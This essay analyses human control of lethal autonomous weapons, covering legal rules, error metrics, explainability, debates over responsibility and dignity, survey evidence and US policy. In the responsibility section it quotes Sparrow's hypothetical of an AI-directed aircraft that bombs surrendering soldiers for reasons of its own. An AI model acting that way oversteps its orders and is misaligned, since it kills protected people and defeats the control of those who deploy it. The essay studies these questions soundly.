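# Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Tradeoff Between Accuracy and Explainability in Targeting

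## Autonomous weapons, targeting decisions and the terms of the debate

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, is a clear example. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. It aborts if the radar stops emitting. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that people decided that active hostile radars were lawful targets, assembled the library and set how confident a match had to be, but nobody picked the particular radar that the Harpy hits.

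Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They have not agreed on a protocol for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference settled for another two years of work, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), although the UN, humanitarian organisations and many countries had pressed for negotiations on binding rules. Most of the debate is about how much control people must keep over decisions to kill. Some who want that control also want targeting software whose reasoning a person can follow, because they doubt that anyone can control what they cannot understand. Others reply that a system that hits the wrong people less often is better, even if nobody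 can explain how it works.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. The disagreement is mostly at the edges. Nathan Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), finds a predominant view that these are weapons that, after activation, can select and engage targets without human input at the time. The US Department of Defense used nearly the same words in its 2023 directive. Campaigners emphasize sensors. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines the weapons as those that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor processing rather than human input. The UN's expert group on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (the GGE on LAWS) uses a longer definition, with verbs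 that states argued over for years. Its negotiating draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. A drone that a pilot flies and fires by remote control is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its software. The Harpy qualifies even though it identifies targets simply by matching signals against a library. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, likewise notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication.

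People limit what such a weapon may hit by giving it a target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. In practice, these conditions are sensor characteristics, such as a radar signature, a heat pattern or the outline of a tank. Writing the profile does not amount to choosing the target. The UN draft explicitly states that a weapon remains a LAWS even though a human operator set its target parameters.

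The hard cases lie between targeting a profile and targeting a particular object. CNAS (2021), a Washington defence think tank, describes an American missile designed to release six submunitions over a group of vehicles that people had selected, after which each submunition would search for its own vehicle to attack. It is unclear in such a case whether the people or the submunition chose the target. The chair of the UN group addressed this on 4 September 2026, the day the group adopted its final report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished a specific group that the attackers have identified, such as one formation, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to hit. A weapon that chooses within a class meets the definition. By implication, a submunition sent at one known tank column falls outside the definition, but would fall inside it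 if sent to look for tanks across a district. He added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

Navies have used weapons of this sort for decades. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the US Navy's description of Phalanx as performing its own search, detection, tracking and engagement. The paper also mentions sentry systems on the borders of South Korea and Israel whose sensors detect approaching soldiers.

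### From detection to strike

Suppose a drone is watching a road along which an enemy moves rocket launchers. Whoever or whatever does the work, an attack involves roughly these steps:

1. Detect: a sensor registers that something is there, perhaps a warm shape on the road.
2. Classify: the shape is a rocket launcher and not, to borrow Sari's contrast, an ice-cream van.
3. Identify: this launcher is the very object that the attackers mean to hit. Soldiers call this positive identification.
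4. Check the law: the launcher is a lawful target, and the expected harm to civilians nearby is not excessive.
5. Approve: someone with authority gives the order.
6. Strike.
7. Assess: the attackers find out what they hit, and whether they need to strike again.

Targeting is less orderly in practice. Sari describes NATO's process for planned strikes, in which staff find and develop a target, test the intelligence and validate the target as lawful before anyone ranks it for attack. The crew must still confirm the target's identity immediately before firing. For targets that appear suddenly, the same checks are compressed into a much shorter sequence. In the UN talks, "identify" can mean finding new targets and matching them to a profile as well as recognising an intended one, so it covers most of the first three steps.

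A human is in the loop when a strike cannot happen until a person approves it, so a person always carries out step 5. A human is on the loop when the system runs from detection to strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This arrangement suits ship defence, where a missile seconds away leaves no time for approval. A human is out of the loop when nobody can approve or stop the strike after launch, as with a munition that searches for targets without any link to its crew. The US directive counts on-the-loop systems as autonomous too, since its wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons.

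American doctrine may be moving along this scale. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an account by Bloomberg reporters who saw a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The revision describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, so removing that person would not violate a general American ban.

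Human control of a weapon includes the limits people set before launch as well as a person's role at the moment of firing. The UN draft lists several such limits, including those on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may make on its own. An officer who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may have more say over who dies than an operator who has two seconds to approve each strike. That is partly why the terms are contentious. Some states insist on "meaningful human control", which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) takes to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others hold that the necessary human involvement depends on the context of use.

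Decision-support systems are a separate category, though they may use much the same software. They propose or rank targets for a person, who then decides whether to attack. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in the 2026 war with Iran. It searches satellite images, drone feeds, social media and commercial brokers' data for people and objects of interest. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, writes that the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, rank them, and evaluate whether the targeting was legal. By that account, software was involved in the first four steps, and the person came in at the fifth.

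Maven does not fire weapons, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and rules written for autonomous weapons can miss it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, says the proposals in Congress would require "some kind of governance around those too". The distinction also matters for explainability, because an explanation that appears during an attack is useful only if someone is there to read it. The person reviewing Maven's list can do so, but nobody can once a munition has lost its communications link. For that munition, an explanation can help only the people who test it beforehand or investigate afterwards.

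### The three rules of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these systems. Three of its rules govern the fourth step.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as rocket launchers, are military by nature. Others become military objectives through use, as when a civilian lorry carries ammunition to the front, though the lorry may look the same to a camera.

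Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The law sets no ratio between the two, so someone has to judge, for example, how much military advantage destroying a launcher would bring that day and who lives in the house beside it. Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make such judgements.

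Precautions are practical duties that support the other two. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. They must also take feasible care in choosing weapons and methods, and when they can choose between objectives, they must select the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least.

Lawyers disagree about when an autonomous weapon's users can perform these duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body most closely associated with IHL, holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful. Since no human intervenes after activation, users must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon could make, across its whole area and period of operation, would be lawful. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on targets, time and place. Sari answers that users cannot complete verification beforehand,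 because that duty applies to the specific object under attack, and no object is under attack yet at activation. Users may know that launchers are lawful targets, for example, without knowing whether a particular object on the road is a launcher. In his view, the weapon performs part of the duty, which the law permits as long as people remain answerable for it.

Sari's argument is strong on verification but much weaker on proportionality, which he acknowledges the machine cannot adequately assess. He sees three options. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which takes time; assess proportionality itself, which it mostly cannot do; or break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be harmed, which makes it less useful militarily. Under both his position and the ICRC's, people on the road still depend on the weapon's match being correct once it is in the air.

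### Counting errors

Accuracy is how often a system is right. In an imaginary example, software called a classifier sorts vehicles into rocket launchers and everything else. Its makers show it 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers and 900 are civilian.

| | Output "launcher" | Output "not a launcher" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launcher | 90 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicle | 30 | 870 |

Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, here 90 plus 870 out of 1,000, or 96%. The 30 civilian vehicles the software labelled as launchers are false positives, and the 10 launchers it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of "launcher" outputs that are correct, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of real launchers the software finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%.

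If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, a system with 96% accuracy can be wrong about a quarter of the vehicles it marks for attack, and that share grows as launchers become rarer. Accuracy alone can mean very little, since software that labeled every vehicle "not a launcher" would be 90% accurate.

The numbers also depend on the confidence threshold people set for the software to report a launcher. Suppose they raise it, and the classifier now finds only 70 launchers but mislabels only 5 civilian vehicles. Accuracy rises only slightly, from 96% to 96.5%, while precision rises to 93% and recall falls to 70%. The higher threshold is far safer for the drivers on that road but worse for the soldiers within range of the missed launchers. Anyone who claims that one targeting system is "more accurate" than another should say which errors it makes fewer of.

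None of these figures measures whether a strike is lawful. A launcher parked against the wall of a clinic is a true positive if the system classifies it correctly, but striking it may still be a crime.

### Explainable, predictable, reliable, traceable

Sari reports that the UN group's draft of June 2026 went beyond accuracy and required the critical functions of an autonomous weapon to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A system can have some of these properties without the others, though people use the words interchangeably.

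Suppose the imaginary classifier is a neural network, a model whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules that anyone wrote. Engineers test it on a desert range every month, and it makes about the same small number of errors each time. It is reliable in those conditions, meaning that it consistently performs as its makers intended. The unit that uses it stores every image, the software version, the confidence setting and the name of the officer who chose that setting. These records make the classifier traceable, meaning that investigators can reconstruct which data, software and people led to an output.

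A targeting system might label a milk tanker as a launcher. Investigators could learn from the records exactly what happened, but they couldn't tell whether the system had responded to, for example, the cylinder on the back, the shadow or the colour of the road. Such a system lacks explainability, the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a given output.

Then winter comes, and the commander asks how the classifier will handle snow-covered vehicles. Nobody knows, because nobody has tested it on them. In snow, the classifier lacks predictability, the degree to which users can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. If trials showed that it misses half of all snow-covered launchers, it would become fairly predictable in snow, but it would be unreliable there and as opaque as before.

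The Harpy's targeting is easy to explain but only partly predictable. An engineer can point to the signature in its library that a signal matched. Its crew can foresee that it will attack a radar of a listed type, but not which radar it will hit or when, because that depends on which ones the enemy switches on.

The army on that road could also have a second classifier, built from a short list of rules about length, axles and the shape of the launch tube that an operator can read and check. On the same 1,000 vehicles, it would find 85 launchers and mislabel 60 civilian vehicles, for an accuracy of 92.5%. If the more explainable system is less accurate, as it is here, which should the army use, and who should decide?

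The opaque network wrongly marks 30 civilian vehicles for attack and the readable system marks 60, but these counts don't include the operators' review. If operators who can read the rules reject 40 of the 60 mistakes, leaving 20, and those using the opaque network reject none of its 30, the readable system endangers fewer civilians, provided that its operators do not also reject real launchers. Whether operators behave this way is an empirical question, as is whether readable systems have to be less accurate. Who should choose between the systems depends partly on who has the relevant information. A commander can see the road but may never have seen the test results. The ministry that bought the system has those results but can't see the road, and states that settled the choice by treaty would be making it for both of them in advance.

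## The case for requiring human control over lethal force

People support human control over lethal force for different reasons, and those reasons lead to different rules. Greater accuracy will not change the mind of someone who thinks a machine should never kill a person, but a weapon that could reliably recognise a surrender might reassure someone who worries about soldiers surrendering after launch. The main arguments concern dignity, law, responsibility and security.

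### Dignity

Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP in November 2026 that autonomous weapons aimed at people reduce them to data that sensors capture and algorithms analyse, and that this process determines who lives and who dies (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*).

One objection to autonomous weapons would apply even to a border sentry gun that was right every time it identified an approaching figure as an enemy soldier. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that even in war people must acknowledge their enemies as persons, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with this. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die. *Autonomous Killer Drones* reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler principle, that only those capable of responsibility should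 make morally significant choices.

The philosopher Susanne Burri objects that a robot running its targeting algorithm is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Any disrespect would come from the people who launched the weapon, and they may have thought hard about whom it would kill. Artillery crews also shell trenches without knowing who is in them, and few people think artillery is in itself an affront to human dignity.

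The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reply that the lion comparison reduces a decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier with a lawful target in his sights can still decide not to shoot, perhaps because the war is nearly over. A weapon that follows a target profile can't make that choice. This loss is real, but long-range weapons caused it well before autonomous ones did, since a shell can't make that choice either.

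The dignity argument also applies to autonomous attacks on tanks, because the crew die as a result of a sensor match, just as a soldier on foot would. Anyone who wants to ban autonomous attacks on people but allow them on tanks, as the ICRC does, therefore needs a reason other than dignity for the distinction.

### Law

The law provides one argument for human control. It protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, and their status can change within seconds, long after the user has activated the weapon. The ICRC requires users to vouch in advance for every strike, which they can hardly do when the targets are people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it and fire. Countries have no agreed sign of surrender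 either. France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to talk. A wounded man may lie still or wave his arms in pain.

Civilians are even harder to classify. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. The ICRC adds that a swarm that could not recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could violate the old rule against denying quarter.

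A tank, by contrast, remains a military object from one day to the next. Its crew can surrender too, but a user can still predict a tank's legal status far better than a person's.

Proportionality depends on who will be near the target and how much destroying it will be worth, and the user knows neither at activation. A radar matters a great deal on the night that bombers have to fly past it, but perhaps very little a week later. If an attacker sends several munitions against radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the value of each strike to reflect the whole operation. Unrelated strikes need separate justification.

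Attackers must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC considers that instructions given in advance are not enough to meet this duty, and it does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to meet it. If the attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene, the law may have required using that weapon instead.

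The best objection to requiring human control is that human soldiers are a poor standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than people do, since they feel no fear or anger and can be programmed to hold fire when in doubt. He also warned of "daunting problems", above all in telling targets apart. Another objection is that the law has never required a weapon to detect a surrender in mid-flight, a rule that would make artillery illegal.

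The artillery comparison is weaker than it looks, because a shell lands soon after firing, at a place the gunner chose. The newer version of the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, and a mobile radar that was in an empty field at launch may be next to a school by the time the munition finds it. As for Arkin's comparison, Amoroso and Tamburrini accept for the sake of argument that machines may come to outperform soldiers on average, but they argue that machines err differently. Researchers have deliberately fooled image classifiers into taking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes that hardly any person would make. A person who can stop the attack is meant to catch such errors. This is a good argument where the person has time to look and does catch them, but it has little force where a missile is seconds away. Whether people do catch these errors has to be settled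 by evidence.

### Responsibility

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), the most discussed paper on the subject, describes an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. It bombs the soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or to frighten other soldiers who were watching. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

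Sparrow considers holding the programmers, the commander or the machine responsible, and rejects all three options. The programmers built the system to make its own choices, so those choices are not theirs. The commander ordered the machine into action but did not control what it did next. Sparrow says that blaming officers would sometimes make them entirely responsible for actions they had no control over, in a passage that appears in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017). Sparrow rejects holding the machine responsible because nobody can punish it.

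Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for the killing done in war. He holds that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Prosecutors also cannot deter war crimes if they can never identify a culprit. He accepts that nobody will be to blame for some individual accidents, but he rules out any weapon for which this is the typical result.

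People often apply this argument to weapons Sparrow did not have in mind. He was writing about future machines that would learn from experience and act on something like beliefs and desires. He wrote that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A Harpy, which matches signals against a list, is much closer to a missile than to the aircraft he imagined.

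The obvious reply is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they deploy. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Even the ICRC disagrees with Sparrow here, holding that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful.

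Those who believe in the responsibility gap answer that blame has to be fair, and that criminal courts will require this. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander whose weapon mistook a bus for a troop carrier for unforeseeable reasons had neither. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that making the state pay compensation would not fill the gap, because compensation repairs damage but does not condemn a person's act as a criminal conviction does. Blaming a general is less unfair if he agreed in advance to take the blame, but his agreement gives him no more control over the weapon.

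The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Commanders can fairly answer for what a weapon does if they can roughly foresee its behavior and have kept it within limits. If they launch it with no idea what it will hit, they can still fairly answer for the launch, though the charge would be closer to recklessness than to deliberate killing. So the argument supports setting conditions on how commanders use autonomous weapons more strongly than it supports banning every weapon that selects its own targets.

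### Security

The fourth argument concerns the spread of these weapons to many states and groups. Two opposing systems might react to each other faster than anyone could follow, and Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that such runaway interactions could start a conflict nobody intended. Requiring a person's approval would slow attacks enough to give people time to think.

The other fear is that these weapons will spread. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that armed groups could acquire or modify weapons that target people, and that governments could turn them on their own populations. A government that wants to fire on a crowd has so far needed people willing to do it, and autonomous weapons could remove that need. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at whatever fits a profile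 cannot make that judgement. Gisel went further, saying that terrorists, criminal organisations and repressive states will "certainly" use such weapons if they are developed, according to Head Topics.

But terrorists and dictators are the least likely to obey a treaty. If only law-abiding states give up the weapons, they may put themselves at a disadvantage without protecting anyone. The ICRC concedes a similar problem with landmines, which military powers are reluctant to renounce before their potential adversaries do.

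Its answer is to act before armies field the weapons, as states did when they renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995. No army had to give up a weapon it relied on. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came late, but even so, the number of victims fell greatly after it. These precedents are more encouraging for weapons that only an arms industry can make than for autonomy, which Gisel himself describes as a capability that can go into any type of weapon. A treaty might well keep autonomous weapons out of national arsenals, and so out of the hands of groups that buy or steal from them. It would do much less to stop a group that fits civilian software to a cheap drone.

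### What control would consist of

A person sitting at a console is not enough to satisfy any of these arguments. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that someone can be "in the loop" and still lack the information or the options to affect what matters, as when their only job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Someone can also play a real part in an attack without understanding what the system can and can't do.

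Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people with the right capacity to respond to reasons can be responsible for their actions, even if those actions have causes like everything else in nature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this argument to people acting through machines and arrive at two conditions for human control.

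The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers but spare crews who have given up. If its weapon finds launchers perfectly but attacks regardless of what the crews do, it tracks the army's reason for destroying launchers but not its reason for sparing those crews.

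The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who has a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. An officer who doesn't know that the classifier is untested in snow would not qualify as that person for a winter attack, even if he signed the order.

Neither condition requires a person to approve individual strikes. Both may be unmet when an operator approves every strike by reflex, and a weapon that nobody supervises could in principle meet them. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, O'Connell and Asaro take the stricter view that a person must always decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Roorda, nearly at the other extreme, holds that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough.

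The two conditions are hard to apply. It is unclear whose reasons count when the commander and the designer disagree, or how a machine would recognise a moral reason. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise similar questions and propose more practical tests. One is that people's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system, which would rule out blaming an operator who had two seconds to respond.

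The ICRC wants two bans. The first would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The user would have to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains and how the weapon might fail, just as someone using a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can defeat it. The second would cover weapons that target people. The wording the ICRC proposed for it in August 2026 closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine, covering weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

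For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants a combination of limits:

- Targets: only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.
- Area and duration: the further and longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is that the scene no longer matches what its user assessed.
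- Number of attacks: a cap on how many times the weapon may strike.
- Situation: only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision: as far as feasible, a person must be able to watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The limits have to be applied together. A radar is military by nature, but Gisel notes that a loitering munition might dive on one that stands on infrastructure civilians also use. The limit on targets would allow that strike, so the limit on situations is needed to forbid it.

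The scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons is less clear. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, and it is especially worried about systems whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. A neural network that stays fixed after training and testing does not change in that way, though it may be just as opaque. If the ban included all such fixed networks, it would cover a large share of the weapons now in development, but it might cover very few if it applied only to networks that keep learning in the field.

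Human control in this sense does not require a person to approve every shot. The ICRC would let crews keep supervising ship defences without approving each interception. Gisel regards the risks of this use as relatively limited on the high seas.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single rule for every weapon. They give the human three jobs, which correspond to the first three arguments above: to stop a failing weapon before it harms civilians, to be someone whom a court can hold responsible, and to make sure that decisions about life and death come from a moral agent. How closely a person has to be involved then depends on the weapon and its use. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

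| Level | Division of work |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks, following goals from the planning stage, with no further human involvement |

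Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on rules for exceptions, specifying what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. A purely defensive weapon used against objects might need only level 4. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people selected during planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It could also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as a desert, because the operator could still see whether anyone had surrendered. A weapon's ability to loiter, swarm or learn is a reason for more control. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on time and space are so tight that a person is effectively choosing the target.

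Under the scheme, the level depends on who actually chose the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign level 1 when a crew fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They are warier of Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box its operator has drawn on a map. The British armed forces seem to have been wary too. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified, laser-guided version that would let a person pick the target, because the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

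Amoroso and Tamburrini's plan differs from the ICRC's mainly in how it treats weapons that nobody thought of. The ICRC would allow such weapons if they complied with its bans and limits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the targets until states agreed otherwise. Their approach is safer, but it depends on states agreeing on exceptions one by one, and states have failed for more than a decade to agree on a treaty.

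### Evidence about public conscience

The Martens Clause in the Geneva Conventions confirms that people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Public opinion therefore has some bearing on the legal argument as well as the political one.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults online between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the amount of human involvement varied. The respondents also said how far they agreed with several statements, including that machines should never make decisions about life and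 death without human control. These are some of the average answers in four of the countries:

| | UK | Germany | France | Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
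| AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.14 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. People agreed very strongly with the principle of human control but were roughly neutral, or mildly favourable, about a weapon that seems to violate it.

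Jungherr and colleagues also combined three statements against lethal autonomy into one measure of opposition, which had practically no relation to support for the six uses taken together. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the measure predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system (standardised coefficient −0.17), but the belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor (0.74). Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were, if anything, slightly more favourable to its military use. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want only their adversaries to have it, the same worry that allows the security argument to support either side.

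The question described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which may suggest a ship's missile defences more than a drone hunting for people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have shown a stronger link with principled opposition. In each of the four countries, between 23% and 33% of respondents gave no rating for the autonomous system, while over 90% answered the question about the principle. The sample also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

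The survey is therefore good evidence that people care about human control, but not that they want to ban every autonomous weapon. It had no question about what counts as control. Someone who gave the principle a 7 and the defence system a 5 may have thought that limits set before launch were enough control, or may not have noticed the conflict.

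## The case against a fixed human-in-the-loop rule

Most governments that reject a human-in-the-loop rule still accept that people are responsible for every attack, but they do not think a person must approve each one in advance. In their view, a captain who switches on his ship's guns, sets the sector they may fire into and monitors them is responsible for whatever they hit, even though he never approves an individual shot.

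The rule they reject is also stricter than what many supporters of human control want. The ICRC would let some weapons select their own targets within tight limits, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow exceptions that states had agreed on. The arguments below are much stronger against requiring approval of every strike than against looser limits like these.

### Existing law

No rule in the law of armed conflict expressly requires a person to approve each strike. The law governs what commanders may attack and what they must check first. A commander who sends out a weapon with no good reason to believe it can tell rocket launchers from lorries already breaks the law. bdnews24 (2026) reported from the talks in Geneva that Russia and the United States are among the states that consider existing law sufficient.

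A rule requiring human approval for each strike might even reward the wrong behaviour, since it would allow an operator to approve every strike by reflex but forbid a commander to use a weapon without such approval, even one carefully confined to empty sea.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN group, explained the other side's answer to Reuters. The law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, so there may be gaps in accountability when a machine selects targets. Some states had also complained that "human control" is not a term in existing law. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Pakistan replied that this was the wrong test and that states should ask whether the safeguards can deal with this century's problems.

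Another problem is that existing law is not the same for every state. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said on 4 September 2026 that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the detail on precautions in attack. Turkey added that accepting the group's text did not mean it regarded the duties in it as binding on everyone by custom. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol either. When these governments call existing law sufficient, they may not mean the same law. That is a good reason to write down common rules, but it does not show that one of them should require human approval of every strike.

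### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense has had a written alternative to a fixed human-in-the-loop rule, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment means a broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The captain's decision to switch on his guns could therefore be enough, since the directive does not require anyone to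 approve each strike.

Its actual requirements are mostly about what happens before a weapon reaches a battlefield:

- Senior review: three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.
- Testing: the weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If its software changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again.
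- Limits: the weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input.
- People: operators need training in what the weapon can and can't do, and a display they can readily understand. Those who authorise or operate it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, a duty that the 2023 revision kept, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, explains.

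Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend ships and bases against objects such as incoming missiles. In 2023, Breaking Defense carried an official description of that year's revision as "not a major policy change".

These duties are serious, and the duty to stay within a set time and area resembles what the ICRC wants. But the ICRC would forbid some targets, whereas a weapon that targets people on foot could in principle pass the American review. The directive is also departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress has limited this freedom a little by requiring the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to notify Congress of any waiver.

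On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the 2023 text within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. Tan described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon appears not to have published one by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

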